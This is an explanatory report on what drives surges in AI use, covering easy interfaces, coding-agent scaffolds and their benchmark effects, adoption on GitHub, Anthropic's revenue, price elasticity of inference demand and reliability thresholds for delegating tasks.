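Kahn compares ChatGPT with Netscape Navigator. Browsers had existed since 1990, but he says Navigator introduced most people to the internet in 1994. Several technologies have similarly stayed with specialists until one product made them easy to use.

| Product | Launch | Age of the technology | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisiCalc, a spreadsheet for the Apple II computer | 1979 | Personal computers: about four years | About 700,000 copies in six years |
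| Mosaic, a graphical web browser | 1993 | The public web: about two years | Web servers rose from about 50 to over 500 within the year, and to about 10,000 by the end of 1994 |
| iPhone | June 2007 | Smartphones: about 13 years | A million sold in 74 days |
| Apple's App Store | July 2008 | The iPhone: one year | 10 million downloads in the first weekend, a billion in nine months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | GPT-3: two and a half years | A million users in five days |

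VisiCalc gave businesses a reason to buy the Apple II, which had mostly appealed to hobbyists. A manager could change one figure and see every total that depended on it update, without writing a program. VisiCalc still took years to spread. At first it ran only on the Apple II, and most buyers also needed to buy a computer for well over a thousand dollars.

Mosaic, a web browser developed at a computing centre at the University of Illinois, showed text and pictures on the same page and was easy to install. It spread much faster than VisiCalc, but changes in the rules for using the web and its main rival, Gopher, also helped. In April 1993 CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, put the web's basic software in the public domain. At about the same time, the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for some users of Gopher. The timing makes it hard to separate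 the browser's effect from that of the rule changes, and a similar problem arises in explaining ChatGPT's spread.

The iPhone is even harder to interpret. Its touchscreen was both a hardware advance and an easier way to use a phone. The App Store opened one day before Apple began selling the iPhone 3G, which cost \$199 with a phone contract, compared with \$499 for the cheapest iPhone at the original launch. Annual sales rose from 1.4 million in Apple's 2007 financial year, which included only the iPhone's first three months, to 11.6 million in 2008 and 20.7 million in 2009. Apps, the lower price and Apple's expansion into many new countries all contributed to that rise.

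VisiCalc, Mosaic and the iPhone were chosen as precedents because they succeeded, so they can't show how often a new interface succeeds. A fair sample would include products such as BlenderBot 3, whose easy interface brought no surge in use. The precedents are more useful for judging how fast a surge can be when it happens. VisiCalc and the iPhone spread only as quickly as people bought expensive devices, and Mosaic's users needed an internet connection, which few homes had in 1993. By 2022 billions of people already had a phone or computer with a browser, so they could try ChatGPT within minutes of hearing about it.

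## Do agent tools release capability that models already have?

In a plain chat window, a model can suggest a fix to some code, but the user has to find the right file, paste it in, apply the fix, run the program and paste back any error. Coding agents do those steps themselves. The best known, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each run a language model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that lets the model edit files and run programs. If those manual steps were what kept people from handing whole tasks to AI, the scaffold alone should have released a lot of unused capability.

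### How a coding agent fixes a bug

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model inside a coding agent still only produces text. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

Suppose a shop's website crashes whenever someone opens the page of a new product, and a developer types a one-line request to fix it.

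| Step | What the model produces | What the scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | A request to search the code for "average rating" | Runs the search and returns the file, in which the site divides by the number of reviews (new products have none) |
| Plan | A plan to give products without reviews a rating of zero | Keeps the plan on record, next to the project's own instructions for running tests |
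| Edit | New lines of code | Asks the developer's permission, if the settings require it, and changes the file |
| Run tests | A request to run the project's tests | Runs them and returns an error message from one that failed |
| Read the error | A diagnosis: the zero puts new products on the "worst rated" list | Supplies the record of earlier steps, so the model can connect the error to its own edit |
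| Try again | An edit that leaves the rating blank, and a request to rerun the tests | Changes the file and returns the news that every test passed |

The model then writes a closing message without a tool request, which ends the loop. It wrote every line of the fix and might have written the same lines in a chat window. But its first answer was wrong, and in a chat the developer would have had to discover that.

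The loop also creates a memory problem, because the model receives the whole record again at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 40,000 tokens long after 20 steps, but the model has processed 420,000 in total. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. A scaffold therefore has to choose what to keep, and that choice can matter a great deal.

### The same model in different scaffolds

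ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). The full run cost about \$19,000 with the adapter and \$26,000 with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. On games it solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting,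 Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tripled when OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI was testing its own product and had reason to want a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

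The model still mattered more than the harness. Many news reports, including one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points. Changing Astra's harness added another 37. It is debatable whether those 37 points count as released capability, because OpenAI already offered both settings to developers, so Astra's score in the Standard harness may have understated what customers could already do.

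METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did better than METR's default scaffolds, as measured by the length of task that the models could complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the commercial products and in its own scaffolds. One of these scaffolds, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. The other, Triframe, consults an adviser, itself a language model, before every action. Because METR's scaffolds already supply tools and a loop, the test shows only that a more elaborate scaffold added little to a simple one.

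Opus 4.5 got the opposite result on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published scientific findings. It did far better in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own scaffold, especially after the organisers corrected some grading errors.

### Why the gain varies

A loop helps most when the model is fairly good but unreliable, and when something can tell it that it has failed. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the tests recognise a correct fix. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is

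$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Three attempts raise a 40% chance of success to 78%. They raise a 2% chance only to about 6%, and a model that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. A model that has misunderstood the problem may repeat its mistake, although the error message may lead it to correct the misunderstanding. Without tests, the model may stop at its first wrong answer, which is one reason agents caught on in programming before fields such as legal drafting.

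The gain also depends on what the previous scaffold lacked. ARC-AGI-3 games are long, and a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules repeatedly, so better memory helps a lot. METR's default scaffolds apparently lacked nothing that mattered for its tasks.

Finally, the model has to be able to use the loop. In spring 2023 a scaffold called Auto-GPT let GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out. It received more than 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, but it often got stuck repeating steps, and few people came to depend on it. Developers have since trained models specifically to call tools and work through long sequences of steps, so some of the apparent benefit of scaffolds comes from that training.

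In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. They estimated that most of the techniques improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. But published techniques tend to be the successful ones, and the models were much weaker than today's, so the estimates are more useful as history than as a guide to what a new scaffold would add now.

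### How far coding agents have spread

Coding agents often leave traces in the projects they work on. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub for signs of 63 different agents. The main signs were files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, and commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as author or co-author. They counted only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars. Two researchers checked samples of about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests (proposed changes) by hand and found very few clear errors.

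By 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files and another 12,951 had only agent commits. Together they make up 22.2% of the sample. That is probably an undercount, because developers can switch the traces off. Among projects with agent files, only 61.03% also had visible agent commits. If commits are equally hard to detect in projects without such files, the number of adopters among those 112,551 projects would be

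$$112{,}551\times\frac{11.51\%}{61.03\%}\approx 21{,}220,$$

where 11.51% is the share with visible agent commits. The total would then be 28.7%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, since nobody knows whether developers who leave no files hide their commits at the same rate.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), a follow-up, repeated the search in early April. The lower estimate of adoption for essentially the same projects had risen to 26.5%. Adoption had grown from very little at the start of 2025 to 22% about a year later, then rose by more than four points in about six weeks, roughly twice the earlier average pace.

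The follow-up also covered 12,794 projects created after August 2025, and 72% to 76% of those had adopted an agent. Among projects with agent files and enough commits to judge, 42% of the new ones used agents in more than a fifth of commits, compared with 20% of the older ones. But many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools are unusually likely to use an agent. Agents also make it easier to reach the 5,000 lines and 100 commits required for inclusion within a few months, so the sample favours projects that use them. Neither study covers private company code.

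Revenue is another measure of adoption. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, after a preview in February. By November its run-rate revenue had reached \$1 billion, and by February 2026 Anthropic put it at more than \$2.5 billion, out of \$14 billion for the whole company. Claude Code's share understates how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, because other companies also pay to use Anthropic's models in their coding tools.

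Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing allow a better test of whether growth left its earlier trend.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | \$0.38 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | \$0.79 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | about \$1.4 billion | about 75% |
| October to December 2025 | about \$2.0 billion | about 45% |
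| January to March 2026 | \$4.7 billion | about 130% |
| April to June 2026 | \$11.6 billion | 145% |
| July to September 2026 | \$17.0 billion | 47% |

The first two figures appear in Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The figures for the second half of 2025 are estimates based on the year's total of \$4.585 billion, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and a rounded growth rate of 1,200% for the first nine months of 2026, from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

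Even allowing for rounding, growth appears to have slowed through 2025 and then more than doubled in early 2026. That fits the definition of a surge, and the surge lasted at least until June. Much of the growth came from existing customers, who by September 2026 were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The figures cover everything Anthropic sells, so they don't show how much of the growth came from coding agents.

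### What changed in November 2025?

Better models probably explain most of the surge at the turn of the year, but they needed the scaffold, and developers took a month or two to learn what the two could do together.

The argument for crediting the models rather than the tools is based on timing. Claude Code was nine months old when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that he had not been using Claude Code every day because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. With Opus 4.5, it solved most of his everyday coding problems correctly. He found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, improved Codex in a similar way. He also attributes his two later turning points to new models. In mid-2026, models arrived that could pursue a goal by brute force when given the right tools, and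 that autumn models improved rapidly at 3D modelling and game design.

None of this required a leap in capability. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes the November models as incremental improvements that turned coding agents from tools that made frequent mistakes into ones reliable enough for daily work. METR likewise judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from the same family, to be an incremental improvement in line with the existing trend. A modest gain could increase use a lot if many developers had similar limits on how much correcting they would tolerate.

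The scaffold matters more in explaining what happened before November. Claude Code reached its first billion dollars of run-rate revenue mostly with older models, so many developers already found it worth paying for. Because they had already installed it, a better model could reach them at once. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". The essay names GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's contribution, while Willison names GPT-5.1, and both accounts are enthusiasts' recollections. Anthropic was also improving Claude Code throughout the period, so no one has a clean comparison of the old and new models in an unchanged tool.

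Word of mouth helps to explain the delay. According to Willison, many developers spent the December holidays tinkering with the new tools and were ready to use them for real work by January. Willison also collected posts about the November change, including one in which Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, describes moving from simple scripts to increasingly ambitious projects. Such posts could persuade other doubters to try again. But enthusiasts had been recommending coding agents all year, so this many sceptics probably would not have changed their minds unless the tools had improved. Developers who tried again and gave up also had less reason to write about it.

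The GitHub data suggest a similar delay. Among the new projects in the April 2026 sample, Robbes and colleagues found agent files in about 44% of those at least six months old, 59% of those begun around the turn of the year and 69% of those begun about a month later. The rise was fastest over that last month, roughly two months after the November models. Some of the rise must come from how projects qualified for the sample, since a very young project is more likely to qualify if an agent wrote much of its code.

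OpenClaw is a better example of a scaffold spreading without a new model. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. People use a messaging app such as WhatsApp to send instructions to an agent that can use the files and programs on their computer. They can choose which company's model it runs on. OpenClaw attracted little notice for two months, then passed 100,000 GitHub stars by the end of January 2026. The models it used were already available, so the surge more likely came from the new way of reaching them and the publicity. Stars measure interest rather than use, as Auto-GPT had shown, but some developers also built on OpenClaw. Robbes and colleagues list "openclaw" among the topics over-represented in new projects.

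Later events partly test how much the model matters. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, although Claude Code was still on sale and far better known than before. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and GPT-6 Astra impressed them. There are other possible reasons. Hindustan Times reports that companies had begun to cap their engineers' spending on AI after a brief craze for using as many tokens as possible, and Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), asks whether demand for Claude Code was nearing saturation. Saturation across the whole market is hard to reconcile with the growth of Codex, whose daily use increased tenfold in under three months from early August.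 Some of that growth probably came from developers switching from other coding agents to whichever one had the better model.

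## How much does use grow when inference prices collapse?

A coding agent may process 420,000 tokens in a 20-step job. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three related models, in July 2026, reading that many tokens cost 42 cents before any discount for repeated text. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut that to about 8 cents. A company running a million such jobs a month would save over \$330,000. It might also run more jobs, depending on its price elasticity, or how strongly its use responds to price.

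Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity used rises when the price falls by 1%. If $Q$ is the quantity and $p$ the price, then

$$\varepsilon=-\frac{d\ln Q}{d\ln p}.$$

For a large cut from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the average elasticity is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln(Q_1/Q_0)}{\ln(p_0/p_1)}.$$

Spending is price times quantity. A 1% price cut takes about 1% off spending and adds about $\varepsilon$% through extra use, so spending rises only if the elasticity exceeds one. An 80% price cut would have these effects:

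| Elasticity | Use afterwards | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 45% of the old level |
| 0.78 | 3.5 times | 70% |
| 1 | 5 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11 times | 2.2 times |

The Jevons effect is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. It also requires an elasticity above one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that price in a competitive market equals the cost of the resources used, so total resource use rises only if total spending does. Use can surge without a Jevons effect, as in the first two rows of the table.

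### The price of a token, a capability and a finished task

Among good cheap models, the price of a token has fallen enormously over the years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists GPT-3 at \$60 per million input tokens in June 2020 and Google's far better Gemini 2.0 Flash at \$0.10 in February 2025. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, with no steady decline among the most expensive. These rates are rough, partly because Du sorts models into tiers by price, so a model that becomes much cheaper can drop out of its tier.

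Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers more often release a better model at close to the old model's price, which lowers the price of a given capability.

To measure that fall, Zhu placed 782 models on a single capability scale, using 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated how prices changed at each level. The estimated fall was about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Studies that follow the cheapest model to reach a fixed benchmark score find much faster falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and Cottier and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, put it at ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the score. These studies cover different periods. They also reflect a cheap new model immediately,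 even if hardly anyone uses it, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

The price of a finished task is the most useful of the three measures and the least certain. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember had the same price per token for short prompts. Willison reproduces results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which the two scored about the same at a high reasoning setting, but a task cost 25 cents with Haiku and 12 cents with Ember. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish any fall after adjusting for quality, but could not test their estimate because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in summer 2026.

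| What the price buys | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A token from a model already on sale | Down about 7% | Zhu |
| A token of constant quality, across the market | Down about 40% | Zhu |
| A fixed benchmark score, from the cheapest model that reaches it | Down 80% to 90% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A finished task | Down about 92% | Emberson and Roodman |
| A finished task of constant quality | No fall established | Zhu |
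| A benchmark run with the best models | Up 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

The last row helps explain why bills often don't fall when capability gets cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers paid about the same average price per token throughout 2025, while the typical token came from an increasingly capable model. Many customers evidently chose to get better answers rather than pay less per token.

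Prices also fall in steps, which makes them a more plausible trigger for a sudden rise in use than the annual rates of decline suggest. In Zhu's index, February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Prices had also dropped sharply in the price war of May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at \$5 per million input tokens, compared with \$30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its V2 model at \$0.14. In July OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at \$0.15.

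Du's statistical test finds that 1 May 2024 is the most likely date for a break in the price trend. The test searched many dates for the biggest break, but the reported p-value of 0.005 was calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance, so it overstates the evidence. Du also has no data on use, so the study can't show whether the price war caused use to surge.

Low prices can be temporary. Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026 at prices it had already scheduled to double on 1 December.

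### Estimates of how buyers respond

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Its customers are mostly app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens in the data that Demirer and colleagues collected. These customers don't represent all AI users, but they can compare prices and switch models unusually easily.

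Several companies often host the same open model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate how use responds to price. Their simplest estimate, which compares all models and hosts on the same date, gives an elasticity of 0.55. That is probably too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. When they allowed for differences between models, the estimate rose to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which compares hosts of the same model on the same day and allows for each host's usual popularity, is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and so a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of this response is automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses a host partly by price when customers haven't picked one.

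*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm a16z, found a much weaker relationship in data covering more than 100 trillion tokens. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But this is a trend line across different models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was expensive and heavily used, probably because customers thought it was worth the money. The study makes no causal claim, and its estimate is weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic halved Sonnet's price.

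*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, followed 20 products for 27 weeks. Individual models rarely change price, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products. To separate the effect of price from other influences on demand, he used the number and quality of competing products to predict price. The estimated elasticity was 0.78.

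Lisk's estimate depends on the assumed size of the whole market, which the main version sets at twice the use seen on OpenRouter. If the market is one and a half times that use, the elasticity becomes 1.10, so whether the figure is above or below one depends on an assumption that is hard to check. The price of a product can also fall simply because customers move to a cheaper model within the group.

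### Why switching between sellers isn't growth

Suppose two companies host the same model and each sells 100 tokens. One cuts its price by 10%, and its sales rise to 111 while its rival's fall to 92. The first company's elasticity is about 1.1. But total use rises only 1.5% while the average price falls about 5%, so the elasticity for the two together is about 0.3.

Demirer and colleagues treat their estimate of 1.11 as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect, because total demand must respond less to price than demand from customers who can switch to an identical model. Lisk's estimate of 0.78 also includes switching, since developers can leave one company's value product for another's.

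New model releases offer another way to see whether customers are switching models or doing more. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) compares use of rival models on OpenRouter before and after three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped as the new model replaced it. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, it was soon used more than any comparable model, without a matching fall in the use of any of them. Fradkin concludes that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have greatly expanded the market. The main doubt is that customers may have moved work to OpenRouter that they used to do elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also a new product with strengths besides its price, so price alone doesn't explain its success.

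Use can also rise quickly, mostly for reasons other than price. In Lisk's data, weekly tokens tripled in six months while the posted prices of individual models hardly changed. Some of that growth came from new models. Even so, a before-and-after comparison will overstate the effect of a price cut, because it includes growth that was already under way.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts of summer 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three versions: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna. From 27 July to 14 August, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter. On 30 July OpenAI cut its own prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which raised the total discounts on OpenRouter to 60% and 90%.

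OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the company's price cuts to greater efficiency. But the gains it quantifies, a 20% lower cost of serving the model and over 15% more efficient token generation, are far too small to explain an 80% cut. Competition probably mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

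OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. The elasticities and spending in this table are calculated from its figures.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price from 30 July, relative to launch | 40% | 10% |
| Daily tokens, relative to before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
| Implied elasticity | $\ln 5.6/\ln 2.5\approx 1.9$ | $\ln 13.8/\ln 10\approx 1.1$ |
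| Implied spending, relative to before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by only 11%, so the growth in use of Terra and Luna clearly had a cause specific to them. The exact elasticities are less certain. The discount was only 50% for the first three of the 19 days, and using the average price over the whole period raises the elasticity to about 2.0 for Terra and 1.4 for Luna. But the baseline inflates the estimates, because it covers the models' first weeks on sale, when use of a new model usually grows anyway. Comparing with Sol corrects for some of that growth, though a cheap model may catch on at a different pace from a flagship. Customers may also have chosen longer reasoning once tokens were cheap, in which case the number of tasks rose less than the number of tokens.

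Even if these elasticities are right, they describe two small products, and a product with less than 1% of the market can grow tenfold by attracting a small fraction of its rivals' business. Terra and Luna together rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points, about three quarters of that 7.1-point gain, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9.

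However, a developer can lose share while its use grows. Most other developers' token counts rose during the discount, though Anthropic's did not. OpenRouter reports that OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that total use grew by no more than about 15%. In Lisk's data from the previous winter, OpenRouter's volume was growing by about 4% a week, enough to add 12% over the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods. This rough calculation suggests that the discount had little effect on total use. The effect would be larger if OpenRouter's underlying growth had slowed by the summer.

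Some of the extra use may also have moved to OpenRouter from other services. OpenAI's list price cuts applied to its own service and to Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). A developer who already bought Luna directly from OpenAI could have halved the bill again by switching to OpenRouter, which would increase use on OpenRouter without increasing total AI use.

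More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. In the six days afterwards, 32% of them used the models again, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Total daily tokens were 38% higher than during the discount, even though both models' prices doubled when it ended. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", large customers who had presumably finished moving their work over. These numbers don't show whether use would survive a return to the old price, because OpenAI's list-price cuts stayed in place and Luna still cost 80% less than at launch.

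OpenRouter earns a percentage of what its customers spend, so it has an interest in showing that discounts increase volume, but its report does include unflattering details such as the low retention rate and the short follow-up. Sol's use later jumped when it got its own 50% discount on 17 August, which partly replicates the result. On 21 August OpenAI also cut Sol's list price, by 20% for input and a third for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this cut as a promotion that will run until at least 21 November.

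### New uses or existing demand?

Over days and weeks, a price cut seems mainly to move existing demand between models, because switching models on OpenRouter takes little work, while designing, testing and selling a new product takes months. In OpenAI's announcement, Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, says Luna is enabling uses that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. OpenAI chose the quotation, but it plausibly illustrates the delay, since these uses would appear in the data only after Replit had built something and found customers for it.

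Companies that are rationing AI could respond faster. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that rising bills were leading companies to curb use and look for cheaper models. A firm that runs a working system on only a tenth of its documents could extend it to the rest as soon as the price fell. A price collapse is most likely to cause a surge in use among such firms, because cost is the only barrier left.

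For many other users, tokens are a small part of the cost. If a task takes \$1 of tokens and \$9 of an employee's time to check the result, a 90% fall in the token price cuts the total cost by only 9%. People who use free chatbots already pay nothing for an extra question. OpenAI left its subscription prices unchanged in July 2026, so subscribers only gained more use of Terra and Luna from the same allowance.

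Over a year or more, cheaper inference probably opens many new uses. Demirer and colleagues stress that their estimate applies only to the short run and that firms may take time to decide how far to use AI. They say the huge growth in tokens across the industry is consistent with a larger long-run response. But models and tools also improved over the same years, the public became more familiar with AI, and nobody has separated these effects from that of price. The best test would be a large, permanent price cut on an unchanged model, with at least a year of data from every seller. Luna's list-price cut could have been such a test, but within two months OpenAI had released a successor at half the price.

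## Does use jump once AI is reliable enough?

Cheaper tokens save little when most of a job's cost is paying someone to check the result. A more reliable agent needs less checking, which can make whole jobs worth giving to AI for the first time. A small gain in accuracy at each step may be enough, because errors accumulate over a long job.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability $q$, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $q^n$.

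| Success per step | Success on a 20-step job | Longest job with at least 80% success | Longest job with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 4 steps | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 22 steps | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 223 steps | 692 steps |

A seemingly modest rise from 95% to 99% on a test of single steps removes four fifths of the errors and more than doubles the success rate on 20-step jobs.

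Agents can also notice and repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of them, its effective success rate per step is $1-(1-q)(1-r)$. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that, in transcripts of failed runs, newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled without clear feedback that they had gone wrong.

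### When a job is worth handing over

Let $B$ be the saving if the agent succeeds, $L$ the loss if it fails, $C$ the cost of running the agent and checking its work, and $p$ the probability of success. Delegating pays if

$$pB-(1-p)L>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L+C}{B+L}.$$

With a saving of 100, a failure loss of 400 and running and checking costs of 10, the user breaks even at a success rate of $410/500$, or 82%. On the 20-step job, the user would lose 231 on average with an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps. At 99% the user would lose about 1, and at 99.9% they would gain 80. A user who knew these numbers would delegate none of these jobs at 98.9% per step and all of them at 99.1%. As with cost thresholds, total use would jump only if many users had similar break-even points.

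When checking is cheap, users can catch failures before they do harm, which lowers the break-even rate. In the table below, a failure that the user catches costs only what was spent on running the AI and checking its output.

| How the user checks | Average loss per failure | Running and checking | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick look, which misses the failures | 400 | 10 | 82% |
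| Automatic tests that catch 90% of failures | 40 | 10 | 36% |
| Automatic tests that catch every failure | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| An expert review that catches every failure | 0 | 60 | 60% |

With tests that catch 90% of failures, even the agent with 95% success per step is worth using, though only barely. If checking the agent's work costs more than the job saves, the agent isn't worth using at any success rate.

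Better reliability can also lead people to drop an expensive check. The expert review costs 50 more than a quick look, so it is worth having only while the expected loss from failures, $400(1-p)$, is above 50, which means while the success rate $p$ is below 87.5%. Once users drop the review, reviewers' hours no longer limit how many jobs a firm can hand over, so use could rise further.

This helps to explain why AI agents caught on in programming first. Many projects already had tests that run in seconds, and developers can usually undo a bad change before customers see it. The same tests make it easier to train models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a form of training that is harder to use when nobody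 can quickly check an answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which include work that needs more judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's researchers make heavy use of agents that fail more often than they succeed on tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on these tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Between September and October, the median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, grew by 62% to \$2,400. This is consistent with agents being worth using at a low success rate when people can check the work. It isn't a clean test of whether use jumps at a certain level of reliability, because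 OpenAI released new models during the period and its researchers presumably don't pay for their own use.

### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

METR's time horizons roughly measure the length of jobs an AI agent can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and normally runs each agent on every task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from how long the humans took. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. For a job with a break-even rate of 82%, the 80% horizon is the better guide.

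Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file in early October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
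| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

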